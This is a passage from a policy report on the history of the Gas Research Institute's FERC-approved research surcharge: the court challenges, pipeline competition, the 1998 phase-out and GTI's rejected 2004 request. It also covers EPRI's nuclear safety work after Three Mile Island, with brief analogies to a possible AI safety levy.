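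The pipelines bore the risk of a shortfall, because each owed GRI a fixed sum for the year whether or not it collected that much from its shippers, the companies whose gas it carried. If a pipeline's share of the 1980 budget was a tenth, or about $5.5 million, and its collections fell 5% short, it would have to pay about $277,000 out of its own profit. The fixed payments gave GRI a very predictable income and cost the pipelines little as long as they could charge their full approved rates. They became a serious burden once competition forced the pipelines to discount.

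FERC did not give advance approval to everything a pipeline called research. In February 1980 it turned down Texas Eastern, which wanted customers to cover its $3.5 million share of a project to produce gas from coal seams in Alabama. Three partners were ready to fund the other three-quarters, apparently with ordinary financing, and the gas would probably sell for much more than its estimated production cost of $1.75 per Mcf. FERC concluded that the project could go ahead without special treatment, and it thought the results would be of little use at other sites. Broadstone and colleagues took this to mean that FERC would approve only projects that were not feasible otherwise. Such a rule partly corrects the main weakness of full cost recovery, which is that a company loses nothing by charging customers for work it would have done anyway.

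### What the charge brought in

FERC also set charges per dekatherm, a unit of heat equal to one million British thermal units (Btu). A thousand cubic feet of gas contains about 1.03 dekatherms. FERC's *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004) gives figures that make the arithmetic easy to follow. GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute (GTI), had proposed a charge of 0.56 cents per dekatherm on 8.3 trillion cubic feet a year, in an application that FERC rejected. That is 8.3 billion Mcf, so the charge would have raised:

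8.3 billion Mcf × 1.03 dekatherms per Mcf × $0.0056 per dekatherm ≈ $48 million a year

GTI planned to spend $19 million of this on local distribution, $11 million on long-distance pipelines, $7 million each on gas supply and equipment that burns gas, and $4 million on management. A household using 125 Mcf a year would have paid about 72 cents annually.

The charge would have applied to gas that the participating pipelines delivered to local distributors, to pipelines within a single state and to final users. Gas often passes through several interstate pipelines on its way to market, so only the last one would have collected the charge, to avoid charging for the same gas twice. GTI took these rules from GRI's 1998 arrangement.

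In its early years GRI's charge rose quickly. The table shows the budgets and charges for some of the years up to 1996.

| Year | GRI's budget | Charge per Mcf |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Almost $10 million from customers | 0.12 cents |
| 1980 | $55.4 million from customers | 0.48 cents |
| 1988 | $174.9 million requested | 1.51 cents (1.59 requested) |
| 1992 | $200 million | 1.51 cents |
| 1994 | About $202 million | Several rates |
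| 1995 | $210.4 million requested | Several rates |
| 1996 | $218.8 million approved | Several rates |

The 1978 revenue figure comes from Nader, and the 1978 and 1988 charges come from Judge Silberman's 1989 ruling on the 1988 budget, *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. The charge grew more than twelvefold in ten years, or about sevenfold after inflation. By 1988 the household that had paid 60 cents in 1980 was paying $1.89. This was still a very small sum, which helps explain why large industrial customers, rather than households, led the opposition.

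When FERC reviewed the 1988 request, its staff recommended limiting the number of field tests, making manufacturers pay half the cost of those tests, and ending two projects, one on climate prediction and one at the Siljan crater in Sweden. FERC largely accepted the limit and dropped the two projects, but it refused to make manufacturers pay. The approved charge was 5% lower than GRI had requested. FERC also ruled that the charge could not rise above 1.51 cents in the following four years, and *Watching Washington Funding for Gas Research* (Crow, 1992) confirms that it had not.

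A settlement in 1993 replaced the uniform charge with several rates. Under GRI's proposal for 1995, a customer that reserved space in a pipeline and used most of it would pay 21.8 cents a month for each dekatherm of daily capacity, plus 0.85 cents for each dekatherm carried. A customer that used its whole reservation every day would pay a total of about 1.57 cents per dekatherm, slightly more than the old charge. GRI expected to collect $191.7 million through these rates. FERC approved a larger budget for 1996, but in March of that year GRI asked to cut it by a fifth because revenue was falling short, according to the Federal Register notice *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Petition To Amend GRI's 1996 RD&D Program* (1996).

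### Colorado's challenge

FERC's power to approve the charge comes from the Natural Gas Act, which requires pipeline rates to be "just and reasonable" but does not mention a research institute. Colorado's utility commission challenged the 1980 programme in court. It argued that FERC had no authority to rule on GRI's application because GRI did not carry or sell gas, and that 26 of GRI's research areas, including gas furnaces, solar heating and hydrogen, had nothing to do with the interstate transport and sale of gas that FERC regulated.

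The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments in 1981. Van Pelt held that GRI's application took the place of separate applications from its 29 pipeline members (one had joined since 1979), whose rates FERC plainly regulated. He described the procedure as a rare attempt by a government agency to cut red tape. On the second argument, he pointed out that the Supreme Court had repeatedly let the Commission consider matters outside its direct control when setting rates. All 26 areas aimed to conserve gas, and research that saved gas would make supplies last longer and keep customers' rates down.

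Colorado had hoped to benefit from a case FERC had recently lost. In 1979 FERC had approved the Great Plains project, a coal gasification plant in North Dakota that would cost more than $1 billion. Gas customers would have guaranteed its debts whatever happened. The same court struck down the approval in December 1980 because FERC had no authority over synthetic gas until it was mixed with natural gas in interstate commerce. Van Pelt saw important differences in the GRI case. FERC was not supervising any construction for GRI, and GRI spread its money over many kinds of research, with no commercial demonstration plants in its programme. The two rulings therefore let FERC charge customers for a varied research programme, but not for one large, risky plant outside its jurisdiction.

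Van Pelt did not have to decide whether GRI's research would help the customers who paid for it. He noted that Colorado had not argued that the projects would fail or that customers would not benefit if they succeeded.

### The industrial customers' objection

By 1988 the shortage was over, gas was plentiful, and GRI had adapted its research. Edelstein, a GTI official, recalls in *Direct Testimony of Ronald Edelstein* (2006) that GRI at first directed three-quarters of its research at increasing supply and cutting its cost, but only about a third in the 1980s. The share for end uses, meaning appliances, industrial equipment and other ways of burning gas, rose from about 20% to about half. For 1988 GRI proposed to spend $146.7 million on contract research, including more than $82 million (56%) for end uses.

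The Process Gas Consumers Group, which represented industrial users of gas, objected that its members were paying to create more competition for the gas they bought. Some of GRI's projects were meant to win over people who used electricity or other fuels. If those projects succeeded, demand for gas would rise and so would its price at the well. The group was especially worried about uses where other fuels could not easily replace gas. A factory that can burn either gas or oil will switch when gas becomes expensive, which limits how far the price can rise. That limit weakens as more gas goes to customers who cannot switch.

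FERC answered that more efficient equipment would save gas and lower customers' costs, and that a larger market would spread the pipelines' fixed costs over more gas, lowering the cost of transporting each unit. It also relied on the Colorado ruling, which it took as general permission for end-use research.

The court was unconvinced. Silberman noted that in an earlier case transport had made up only about 15% of the average customer's gas bill, and the gas itself about 85%. On those figures, transport would have to become almost 6% cheaper to offset a 1% rise in the price of gas, and FERC had made no finding that it would. The efficiency argument was better, but FERC had counted savings for people who would switch to gas as well as for those who already used it. Silberman imagined a project that cost gas customers a great deal and let half of all households using electricity switch to gas.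 He thought it would be unfair to charge existing gas customers for such a project, however public-spirited it was, and compared doing so to "taxing the Colonies to support the occupying British army".

FERC's own rules already required evidence that research had "a reasonable chance of benefitting the ratepayer in a reasonable period of time". The court now held that "the ratepayer" meant the existing classes of ratepayers, the ones paying for the research. FERC had to find that, if the research succeeded, on balance:

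savings to existing classes of ratepayers > cost of the research + any rise in their gas bills caused by new demand

The savings of people who switched from another fuel did not count. FERC did not have to calculate the result precisely for every project. A "candid, common-sense assessment" of a project's aims was enough, and the court promised FERC considerable latitude in close cases.

The industrial group had also asked for safeguards that relied less on FERC's judgement, such as requiring manufacturers to share project costs or GRI to get more of its income from royalties. A manufacturer that pays half the cost of developing a furnace has much more reason to ask whether anyone will buy it than a pipeline that passes the whole cost on. FERC had rejected these ideas, and the court did not rule on them.

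### Which research passed the test

FERC reconsidered the case, approved GRI's 1988 and 1989 budgets in full, and was taken to court again. Judge Wald (1991), in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, set out the estimates that FERC had adopted. The end-use research would raise demand by 1.1 trillion cubic feet. The added demand would raise the price of gas by 15 cents per million Btu, but fuller pipelines would offset 8.3 cents of that, for a net increase of 6.7 cents. The household that used 125 Mcf would pay about $8.60 more a year, over four times the research charge.

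FERC replied that GRI's supply research would bring enough new gas to market to offset the extra demand. Wald refused to let FERC combine the two programmes this way, because it had counted the benefits of both but the costs of only one. She also rejected the industrial customers' broader claim that research was improper whenever it increased demand, because a much more efficient furnace could leave existing customers better off even if its popularity pushed up the price of gas.

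FERC had sorted the end-use research into three groups according to who would benefit, and the court's rulings largely followed them.

| Kind of research | Who would benefit | Ruling in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| Improvements to equipment that customers already used | Existing customers | Upheld |
| Added uses for existing customers, such as gas-powered cooling | Mostly existing customers | Upheld, except for industrial refrigeration |
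| New uses: gas-powered vehicles, and emission controls for equipment burning other fuels | Almost entirely new customers | Struck down |

The improvements were easy to justify because GRI expected them to save consumers $2.4 billion while adding less than 0.1 trillion cubic feet to demand. For most of the added uses, GRI estimated benefits between 2.6 and 11.1 times the costs. It wrongly included the savings of people who switched to gas, but these made up less than half of the estimated benefits. Halving the lowest ratio still leaves benefits of 1.3 times the costs.

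The emission controls project failed because of a calculation error. GRI estimated that the controls would save consumers $5.66 billion a year, with 8%, or about $453 million, going to existing customers. It then reduced the cost of the new demand by more than 80%, because people might not adopt the technology if gas became expensive, but it did not reduce the benefits. Applying the same reduction to the benefits would have cut the $453 million to about $90 million or less. Wald allowed FERC to redo the calculation and reconsider the project.

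The test protected classes of customers rather than individuals. The industrial groups complained that few existing customers would buy the equipment GRI was developing, but the court said this did not matter as long as their class benefited overall. A household that kept its old furnace could therefore pay the charge, pay more for gas, and get nothing in return.

By GRI's own estimates, the industrial refrigeration project would have cost customers more than it saved them, and the vehicle project offered existing customers no meaningful savings. FERC had defended both projects partly by arguing that they would reduce pollution. Wald held that this benefit did not count, because gas customers would receive it as citizens, like everyone else, and FERC could charge them only for research that helped them as buyers of gas. She also cited a Supreme Court ruling that the Commission had no authority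 to prohibit employment discrimination by the companies it regulated, even though its mandate refers broadly to the public interest.

This part of the ruling matters most for an AI levy. Safety research would protect many people who are not customers of any frontier developer, and a regulator that could count only benefits to paying customers would have to ignore them. Legislators would need to specify in the law creating such a levy that benefits to the public count.

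## How competition between pipelines ended the gas surcharge

### Discounts and a fixed debt

The industrial customers' lawsuits narrowed GRI's research but left its charge in place. Competition did more damage. From the late 1980s, customers who could choose other suppliers could demand discounts, and a pipeline that gave a discount still owed GRI the full amount set for the year.

Suppose a pipeline's approved rate is 50 cents per dekatherm and the research charge adds 2 cents, slightly more than GRI's charge at the time. A customer with no alternative pays 52 cents. A rival offers a factory a rate of 51 cents, and later 47 cents, and the pipeline matches both offers. The table shows who gets the money under the old rule and under a rule that FERC approved in 1993. It assumes that the pipeline's annual debt to GRI equals 2 cents per dekatherm.

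| Customer pays | Old rule: pipeline keeps | Old rule: GRI receives | 1993 rule: pipeline keeps | 1993 rule: GRI receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 cents | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 51 cents | 49 | 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 47 cents | 45 | 2 | 47 | 0 |

Under the old rule, the whole discount came out of the pipeline's own revenue. But no law required a pipeline to belong to GRI. If this pipeline resigned and dropped the charge, it could still sell at 47 cents and keep the full amount. A pipeline that carried a trillion cubic feet a year at such prices would gain about $20 million annually by resigning. It would lose little, because its customers could still buy the better furnaces that GRI's research produced.

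ANR Pipeline and United Gas resigned from GRI, effective January 1, 1993. According to FERC, they said that discounting had kept them from recovering their GRI payments and that their stockholders were making up the difference. Many other pipelines threatened to follow.

It was hard to tell whether stockholders bore the cost. In the example, if the rival is another member pipeline, its price also has to cover the research charge, so customers probably still pay most of it. If the rival sells fuel oil or is a pipeline outside GRI, it has no such charge, and the first pipeline has to absorb the 2 cents. California's utility commission and Ohio's consumer counsel, which represented residential customers, told the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the pipelines had never proved their claim. In *Public Utilities Commission of the State of California v. FERC* (1994), the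 judges called this a complicated empirical question and declined to settle it. They thought the threat to resign was what mattered, whatever the pipelines' reasons.

### The 1993 settlement

GRI proposed a stopgap for 1993, which FERC accepted. Most of the interested parties then negotiated a settlement for 1994 and 1995, which FERC later extended through 1998. Under both arrangements, a pipeline that gave a discount took it out of the research charge first and sent GRI only what was left.

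This change removed a pipeline's reason to resign from GRI. A pipeline selling at 47 cents now kept 47 cents whether or not it was a member. But the first 2 cents of any discount cost the pipeline nothing, so it had little reason to refuse customers who asked for a small discount. An AI levy that developers could waive for customers who threatened to leave would have the same weakness.

A survey by the pipelines' trade association suggested that GRI would lose $43 million in 1993. To make up for the loss, GRI added a monthly charge on the pipeline space that customers reserved, which was meant to raise a quarter of its money in 1993 and half from 1994. Customers who reserve space, called firm customers, pay for it whether or not they use it. Interruptible customers reserve nothing and accept that the pipeline may cut them off when it is full. They were more likely to get discounts, and the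 new charge did not apply to them.

FERC described the new funding as voluntary because pipelines could now discount without having to cover GRI's costs themselves. It was also voluntary, in effect, for customers with enough bargaining power to get a discount, but all other customers still had to pay.

### Why the court let captive customers pay more

When discounted gas stops paying, either other customers pay more or GRI spends less. If a share d of the gas pays nothing, the charge on the rest must rise from c to

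c / (1 − d)

to bring in the same amount. The expected loss of $43 million was a little over a fifth of a budget of about $200 million, so the remaining customers would have had to pay about 27% more. For the household that had been paying $1.89 a year, that is an extra 50 cents or so.

The extra cost fell mainly on captive customers, who had no alternative supplier and therefore got no discount. Many were households and small businesses that bought from a local distributor. The settlement limited the shift by setting a single charge of 2 cents per dekatherm for the smallest pipeline customers and a lower monthly charge for customers that used, on average, less than half of their reserved space. Distributors that serve homes often use less than half because they reserve enough space for the coldest days and leave much of it empty in summer.

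The lower charge made up for only part of the difference. According to FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (1997), steady users paid 26 cents a month for each dekatherm of daily capacity and uneven users paid 16 cents. Both paid another 0.88 cents for each dekatherm the pipeline carried. A distributor that used 40% of its capacity would have paid a total of about 2.2 cents per dekatherm, while a factory that used all of its capacity would have paid about 1.7 cents, or less if it got a discount.

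California and Ohio argued that this was undue discrimination, which the Natural Gas Act forbids. They wanted FERC to keep the uniform charge and deal with resignations if they came. The Philadelphia Electric Company had submitted a study estimating that residential and commercial customers would pay 85% of GRI's budget. FERC rejected the figure because the study assumed that industrial customers would pay none of the new reservation charge.

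The D.C. Circuit ruled for FERC. Silberman wrote the opinion, as he had the 1989 ruling on the industrial customers' complaint. He reasoned that two pipelines had already left, so FERC could reasonably expect more to go, and courts normally defer to an agency's predictions about the companies it regulates. The two states had not disputed that GRI's research was worth having. FERC could therefore conclude that captive customers were better off paying a larger share than losing the research altogether. The settlement might discriminate against them, but not unduly, given "the loaded gun the pipelines were pointing at GRI".

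In a footnote, the court conceded that GRI might lose much the same money whether a pipeline left or stayed, since one that discounted heavily would collect little as a member. But a member would start paying again if gas prices rose and its discounts shrank.

The weak point is the assumption that captive customers gained more from the research than their larger share cost them. Nobody had challenged this assumption, so it had not been tested. By the court's reasoning, the pipelines' ability to leave also justified charging more to customers who could not leave.

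### FERC's plan for a compulsory charge

The settlement kept most pipelines in GRI, but GRI's budget still fell from the $218.8 million that FERC had first approved for 1996 to $170.4 million for 1997. Another pipeline, Koch Gateway, wanted to resign. In December 1996 GRI proposed adding a charge on local distributors and on pipelines that operated within a single state. Many of those who would have paid it protested, and FERC called a public conference for March 21, 1997.

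William Hogan, a professor who sat on GRI's board and its Advisory Council but spoke for himself, warned there that voluntary funding would turn contributors into free riders until no money was left for research. He concluded that only a compulsory programme would pay for benefits as widely spread as GRI's. Leslie Enoch, representing the municipal gas utilities, added that a customer's contribution should not depend on whether it gets a discount, because its benefit from research does not. Warren Mitchell of Southern California Gas suggested compulsory funding for research that served consumers in general and voluntary funding for the rest.

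On April 30, 1997, FERC proposed a plan much like Mitchell's. A charge on all gas carried by interstate pipelines, whether or not the pipeline was a GRI member, would pay for core research, whose benefits are spread so widely among gas consumers that no one company or sector can capture them. The charge would be nonbypassable, meaning that customers could not avoid it by changing supplier, and pipelines could not discount it.

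The example shows why it mattered that the charge covered every pipeline. If the first pipeline matched the offer of 47 cents, it would still keep only 45 cents, but its rival would now have to collect the 2 cents too. If the rival needed to keep 47 cents, it would have to charge 49, and the first pipeline could also charge 49 and keep 47. Resigning from GRI would make no difference. Only sellers of other fuels, or of gas that never entered an interstate pipeline, could still undercut the price, because they would not have to collect the charge.

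GRI had identified about $90 million of its 1997 projects as candidates for the core programme. They covered the environment, safety, basic research, new sources of gas and energy efficiency. If that cost were spread over the volume of gas subject to the charge in 1980, the household burning 125 Mcf would pay about $1 a year. GRI put the remaining research, such as work on gas vehicles, power generation and commercial equipment, at $45 million to $70 million. Shippers who chose to pay for this research would help manage the money.

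The boundary between core and voluntary research was hard to draw. GRI divided its work into 12 business units. FERC expected basic research and environment and safety to be core, and the commercial, industrial, vehicle and power generation units to be voluntary, but the other six, including distribution and supply, contained some of each. FERC planned to examine core projects individually, which would have required many difficult decisions every year.

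FERC made funding compulsory because it had tried voluntary funding for more than three years, saw little evidence that the industry would pay for as much research as consumers needed, and believed that GRI's programme had already fallen below the level that the benefits justified. Much of the support for that last judgement came from GRI and its Advisory Council, which were not neutral, although most speakers at the conference also wanted GRI to continue.

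### Who opposed it

Commissioner Donald Santa voted to begin the proceeding but doubted that FERC had made its case. He pointed out that GRI dated from a time of price controls and shortage, and the gas market had since become competitive. He thought FERC should establish again why the public needed the programme before imposing what he called a "tax" on all interstate gas. He also asked why gas research needed a compulsory charge when EPRI had never had one. But EPRI's own funding was unstable by then, because its members had just cut their contributions sharply.

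Pennsylvania's consumer advocate and the Fertilizer Institute, whose members used large amounts of gas, had opposed GRI's continued support at the conference. Some distributors, mainly in the Midwest, supported GRI but preferred to keep its funding voluntary. In a resolution against GRI's earlier proposal, NASUCA, the national association of state utility consumer advocates, objected that GRI kept putting most of its costs on customers without competitive alternatives. FERC's plan would have dealt with part of that objection by preventing factories from bargaining their way out of the core charge.

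In August 1997 the pipelines' trade association, the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), offered a competing plan to make all of GRI's funding voluntary from 2003. GRI's board adopted it, giving up the compulsory funding that FERC had just offered. GRI may have done so because it preferred five years of reasonably secure income to a long fight over a permanent charge.

FERC noted that some parts of the industry had not helped draft INGAA's plan and sent the matter to a settlement judge. The talks included producers, industrial customers, consumer advocates and municipal distributors. FERC approved the resulting settlement on April 29, 1998, and said it met the objective of "a broad based, voluntary long-term funding mechanism". A year earlier, FERC had concluded that voluntary funding put GRI's research at risk.

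### Seven years of decline

The settlement let pipelines keep collecting a research charge for up to seven years, and they could still discount it. Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998) gives the schedule: $164 million in 1998, $132 million in 1999, $98 million in 2000, $70 million in 2001 and $60 million a year from 2002 to 2004. From 2001, all of the money was for core research. Some East Coast distributors objected that pipelines would discount the charge only in some regions, so customers elsewhere would pay more for the same research.

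The negotiators used a looser definition of core research than FERC had. According to FERC (1999), a project qualified if it mainly benefited gas consumers and had one of several aims, such as improving safety, saving energy or lowering the gas industry's operating costs. A pipeline that lowers its own costs can often keep at least some of the savings, so research of that last kind might have attracted private funding. Under this definition, GRI classified $72.6 million of its $98 million programme for 2000 as core.

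The scheduled amounts add up to $644 million. In 2004, however, the Fertilizer Institute told FERC that GRI had recovered $688 million under the settlement, $44 million more. The figures probably differ because the schedule limited the new commitments GRI could make each year, while the charge also had to pay bills from earlier contracts. For 2000, GRI planned $98 million of new commitments but $135 million of cash spending. FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (2001) reports that GRI collected $134 million that year, $9.9 million less than it had projected.

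GRI's yearly rates allow a rough check. For 1998 it expected $163 million from the charge. If the two parts of the charge each brought in half of that, and the amount of gas that paid stayed the same, then for any later year:

receipts = $163 million × ½ × (monthly charge / 26 + charge per dekatherm / 0.88)

The rates for the other years come from the two notices already mentioned and from notices by FERC (1998), the Federal Register (2000), and FERC again in *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (2003). The table shows the monthly charge for steady users.

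| Year | New commitments, $ million | Monthly charge, cents | Charge per dekatherm carried, cents | Receipts, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 164 | 26.0 | 0.88 | 163 (GRI's forecast) |
| 1999 | 132 | 23.0 | 0.75 | 142 |
| 2000 | 98 | 20.0 | 0.72 | 134 (actual) |
| 2001 | 70 | 9.0 | 0.70 | 93 |
| 2002 | 60 | 6.6 | 0.55 | 72 |
| 2003 | 60 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 53 |
| 2004 | 60 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 31 (seven months) |
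| Total | 644 | | | 688 |

The exact match is luck, because the method ignores small customers and changes in discounting. For 2000 it would have given $129 million, about 4% below the actual figure. Still, the method makes a total near $688 million plausible. The extra $44 million would have gone mostly to work GRI had commissioned before 1998.

The charge ended five months before the deadline. In a letter of May 25, 2004, GRI told Florida Gas Transmission to stop collecting it as of August 1 (FERC, 2004). GRI expected by then to have collected everything the settlement allowed, according to a filing by another pipeline, Texas Gas, summarised in a separate notice (FERC, 2004). Tennessee Gas removed the compulsory charge from its rates but kept a way for customers to contribute voluntarily.

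### GTI asks for five more years

In April 2000, GRI combined with the Institute of Gas Technology, a research organisation founded in 1941, to form the Gas Technology Institute (GTI). On July 1, 2004, a month before the old charge ended, GTI asked FERC for a new one that would raise $48 million a year from 2005 to 2009. Pipelines would again be able to discount it.

*GTI debates* (Lorenzetti 2004) describes the two sides. The American Gas Association, which represented local distributors, put the cost at 67 cents a year for each household. The federal Department of Transportation warned that pipelines were ageing while the industry was spending less on research to keep them sound. Gas producers and industrial customers opposed the request, arguing that voluntary contributions, private research and federal money were already useful and could do more.

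The settlement was a serious obstacle because its signatories had agreed that the charge would end by December 31, 2004, and that none of them would propose or support another one to fund GRI. GTI replied that it had never signed the settlement and was legally a different organisation, the old Institute of Gas Technology under a new name. It also argued that the promise expired with the settlement, and cited a 1998 order in which FERC had agreed that the promise would not bind the parties forever.

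In November 2004 FERC rejected both arguments. GRI's members had all become members of GTI, GRI's website sent visitors to GTI's, and GTI had spent the money from the charge for four years. FERC concluded that "GTI is in fact GRI" and that GTI could not accept the benefits of the settlement while escaping its obligations. FERC also said that the 1998 order released the parties from their promise only if the settlement collapsed early.

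FERC had the stronger argument. A promise not to seek funding after December 31, 2004 would have been worthless if it expired on that day. The industrial customers and producers had put up with the charge for seven more years in return for its end. The Fertilizer Institute said that if GTI wanted to break the agreement, it should return the money so that the parties could contest the case they thought they had settled in 1998.

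FERC based its formal decision on this contractual ground alone. It said ending GRI's charge should not count as a decision "for all time" against cooperative gas research. An unrelated organisation could presumably have applied under the advance approval rule, which remained in force.

### Should an unwilling industry have to pay?

FERC also argued on policy grounds that if the industry and consumers wanted joint research, they would fund it voluntarily. GTI already received about $42 million a year for research from other sources, including $17 million from local distributors. If voluntary support proved inadequate, FERC thought that would show mandatory funding was unjustified. The industry and its customers were supposed to benefit from the research, and FERC was unwilling to override their "consensus in opposition to mandatory funding".

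That conflicts with FERC's reasoning in 1997, when it expected voluntary funding to fall short and treated the shortfall as the reason to make people pay. By Hogan's argument, refusing to contribute is weak evidence about the value of research. In the earlier example of 100 utilities, none would contribute without help from its customers, even though each dollar of research was worth $5 to the group.

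FERC acknowledged that the market had changed a great deal since 1998, but said GTI had not shown how those changes created a need for compulsory funding. It also faulted GTI for failing to prove that private money was inadequate, though FERC had accepted much the same claim in 1997 on fairly thin evidence.

A company's opposition to a compulsory charge suggests that it expects to gain less than it would pay. This is better evidence than a refusal to volunteer, because a company cannot expect others to pay a charge on everyone while it does not. If nearly everyone expected to gain less than they paid, FERC would have been right to refuse. But GTI's proposal would not have charged everyone, because only participating pipelines would have collected the charge and customers with bargaining power could still have avoided it. Some opponents may have objected to the way GTI divided the cost, and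 others may have hoped that federal taxpayers would pay. A spending bill before Congress at the time included $42 million for gas research, $16 million more than the White House had requested.

The industry was also divided. FERC's appendices list 46 supporters, some of them groups of companies, and 21 opponents. The supporters included most of the large distributors, two major groups of pipelines, NARUC, and two parties to the 1998 settlement, INGAA and the American Gas Association. GTI admitted that it had less support than it had claimed in its application. Distributors could usually pass the charge on, while industrial customers and the consumer advocates who spoke for households were closer to the people who would pay. Their opposition therefore deserved more weight than their numbers suggest, but they did not represent the whole industry.

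FERC pointed out that a pipeline could still ask to recover reasonable research costs in its own rate case. That would bring back the scattered, project-by-project reviews that advance approval was meant to replace in 1977. A pipeline that paid for shared research would also again be helping competitors that paid nothing. GTI later sought funding from state commissions instead.

### How much of this was competition?

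Gas had become plentiful well before the charge stopped growing in 1988, so the end of the shortage cannot by itself explain GRI's decline. But it removed the simplest argument for the charge, and it led GRI towards research on new uses for gas, which gave industrial customers a reason to oppose the charge.

GRI lost only a few projects to their lawsuits, but the litigation kept a well-organised opponent active for more than 15 years. The Process Gas Consumers Group, which had brought the 1989 and 1991 cases, helped lead the opposition to GTI in 2004. By then FERC had tired of the conflict, and it cited the acrimony over GRI's applications as one reason to prefer market-funded research.

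Doubts about the value of the research are harder to weigh. The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represented gas producers, complained that GTI had neglected exploration and production and had become a drain on the industry. GRI could point to 170 products that had entered commercial use over five years, and it compared the benefits from 116 of them with its total spending, but critics had little reason to trust a comparison GRI had made itself. Some of its successes were also unwelcome to other gas users. In 1997 the American Gas Association credited new technology with helping gas win 67% of the market for heating new homes, which an industrial customer could see as more competition for the gas it needed.

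The timing suggests competition was the main cause of the breakdown in the early 1990s. Pipelines resigned because of discounts, while FERC, most of the industry and the courts still supported GRI. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government*, the charge paid for as much as $212 million of research in a year. GRI's approved budget had dropped to $170.4 million by 1997, before anyone had agreed to end the charge.

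The rest of the fall, from $170 million to nothing, followed a schedule the parties negotiated. Competition between pipelines did not make the fall to zero inevitable, because a charge on all interstate gas would have removed most of the advantage of leaving GRI. FERC proposed such a charge but dropped it when the pipelines, several large groups of customers and finally GRI itself accepted a plan without it.

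## What the pooled money did for safety, and who decided

### A small share of the budget

Both institutes spent most of their money on cheaper supply, better equipment and new uses for gas or power. EPRI's Nuclear Power Division spent about $65 million in 1985, of which about $22 million went to safety, according to the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*. Most of the rest paid for making plants cheaper and more reliable to run, which sometimes made them safer too. EPRI's members had paid $303 million the year before, so nuclear safety took roughly 7% of its income. That figure excludes any safety work on power lines and coal plants, and perhaps also the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center, which began with separate funding.

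GRI reserved 7 to 9% of its budget for its Environment and Safety unit, according to the National Academies' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development at the Gas Research Institute*. In 1997 that would have been $12 million to $15 million. The share spent on safety could have been higher or lower, because some of this money paid for environmental research and a different unit worked on pipeline corrosion and inspection. The unit that looked for new gas supplies received $25 million to $35 million a year, and research on ways of using gas took about half the budget for much of the 1980s and 1990s.

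GRI ranked most projects by their estimated benefit per dollar, and safety did badly by that measure. The benefit of preventing an accident is an avoided cost, which GRI's managers found harder to justify to their advisory committees than quick savings or extra gas sales. The fixed share protected safety research from that comparison. But by 1997 GRI planned to end the fixed share and make the safety unit compete for money like the others, and staff were working out how to put a dollar value on avoided accidents.

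The federal government spent much more than EPRI on nuclear safety research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, planned to spend about $108 million on this research in fiscal 1986, even after cutting it by about half since 1981. EPRI's work therefore supplemented a large public programme.

### EPRI after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators saw a high water level on one gauge, concluded that the system was too full, and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. By the time they blocked the leak, more than two hours later, the core had overheated. According to EPRI Journal's *Nuclear Safety After TMI* (1980), blocking the leak half an hour earlier would have prevented most of the damage.

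Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, utility executives asked EPRI to investigate. EPRI created the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center (NSAC), which started work by mid-April. EPRI Journal (1979) gives NSAC's tentative budget for the rest of the year as $3.5 million, which utilities would pay through special contributions. Floyd Lewis, representing the investor-owned utilities, said at a public meeting with the regulator that they alone hoped to give NSAC $7.5 million for 1980. That was less than the cost of ten days of replacement power for the plant, at $24 million a month.

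Every nuclear utility helped fund NSAC in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's meeting transcript, *Discussion of Progress, Status & Plans of the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center* (1980), records only one company that expected trouble contributing in 1980, because of a problem with its rates.

The accident had given them all a reason to pay. The regulator ordered every reactor from the same manufacturer to shut down for modifications and stopped issuing new licences for a time. In one poll, public support for nuclear power fell from 69% to 46%. In the model of research funding, r (the loss from helping rivals) was probably negative, because each utility gained when other utilities' reactors became safer. Frontier developers would have a similar reason to cooperate if they expected an accident at one company to bring restrictions on all of them.

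NSAC's engineers reconstructed the accident second by second and published their first report in July 1979. By EPRI's account, the regulator and the industry based many of their later corrective actions on this work. NSAC also studied a precursor of the accident, an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and concluded that the industry needed a better way to pass on what each plant learned.

It therefore began screening incident reports from all American reactors, together with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded to evaluate and improve how utilities ran their plants. They picked out four frequent kinds of event for closer study, including relief valves that stuck or opened when they should not have. A computer messaging system connected about 200 people at 39 utilities and three service companies. When someone at one plant reported a cracked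 turbine blade, other utilities began sending advice within an hour.

In February 1980 the Crystal River plant in Florida lost some of its instrument readings. NSAC's director, Edwin Zebroski, said that NSAC urged other utilities that afternoon to check that they could shut down safely without instruments, and that quite a few began checking immediately. A joint team from NSAC and INPO reached Crystal River within 20 hours, spent seven days there and produced a preliminary report within two weeks. An NSAC engineer then worked with the plant's owner, Florida Power, on 19 follow-up actions.

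### Estimating risk at Oconee

NSAC's next large project, which it was planning in June 1980, looked for accidents that had not happened yet. It would estimate the risk at one of Duke Power's Oconee reactors in South Carolina through probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident down into a chain of failures. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Fault trees then estimate how likely each system is to fail. In the simplest case:

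accidents per year = faults per year × chance that system A fails × chance that system B fails

If the fault happens once in ten years and each of the two systems fails one time in a hundred, an accident should happen about once in 100,000 years, provided the failures are independent. If both systems rely on the same power supply, and it fails one time in a hundred, an accident becomes about a hundred times more likely. Finding such connections is a large part of the work.

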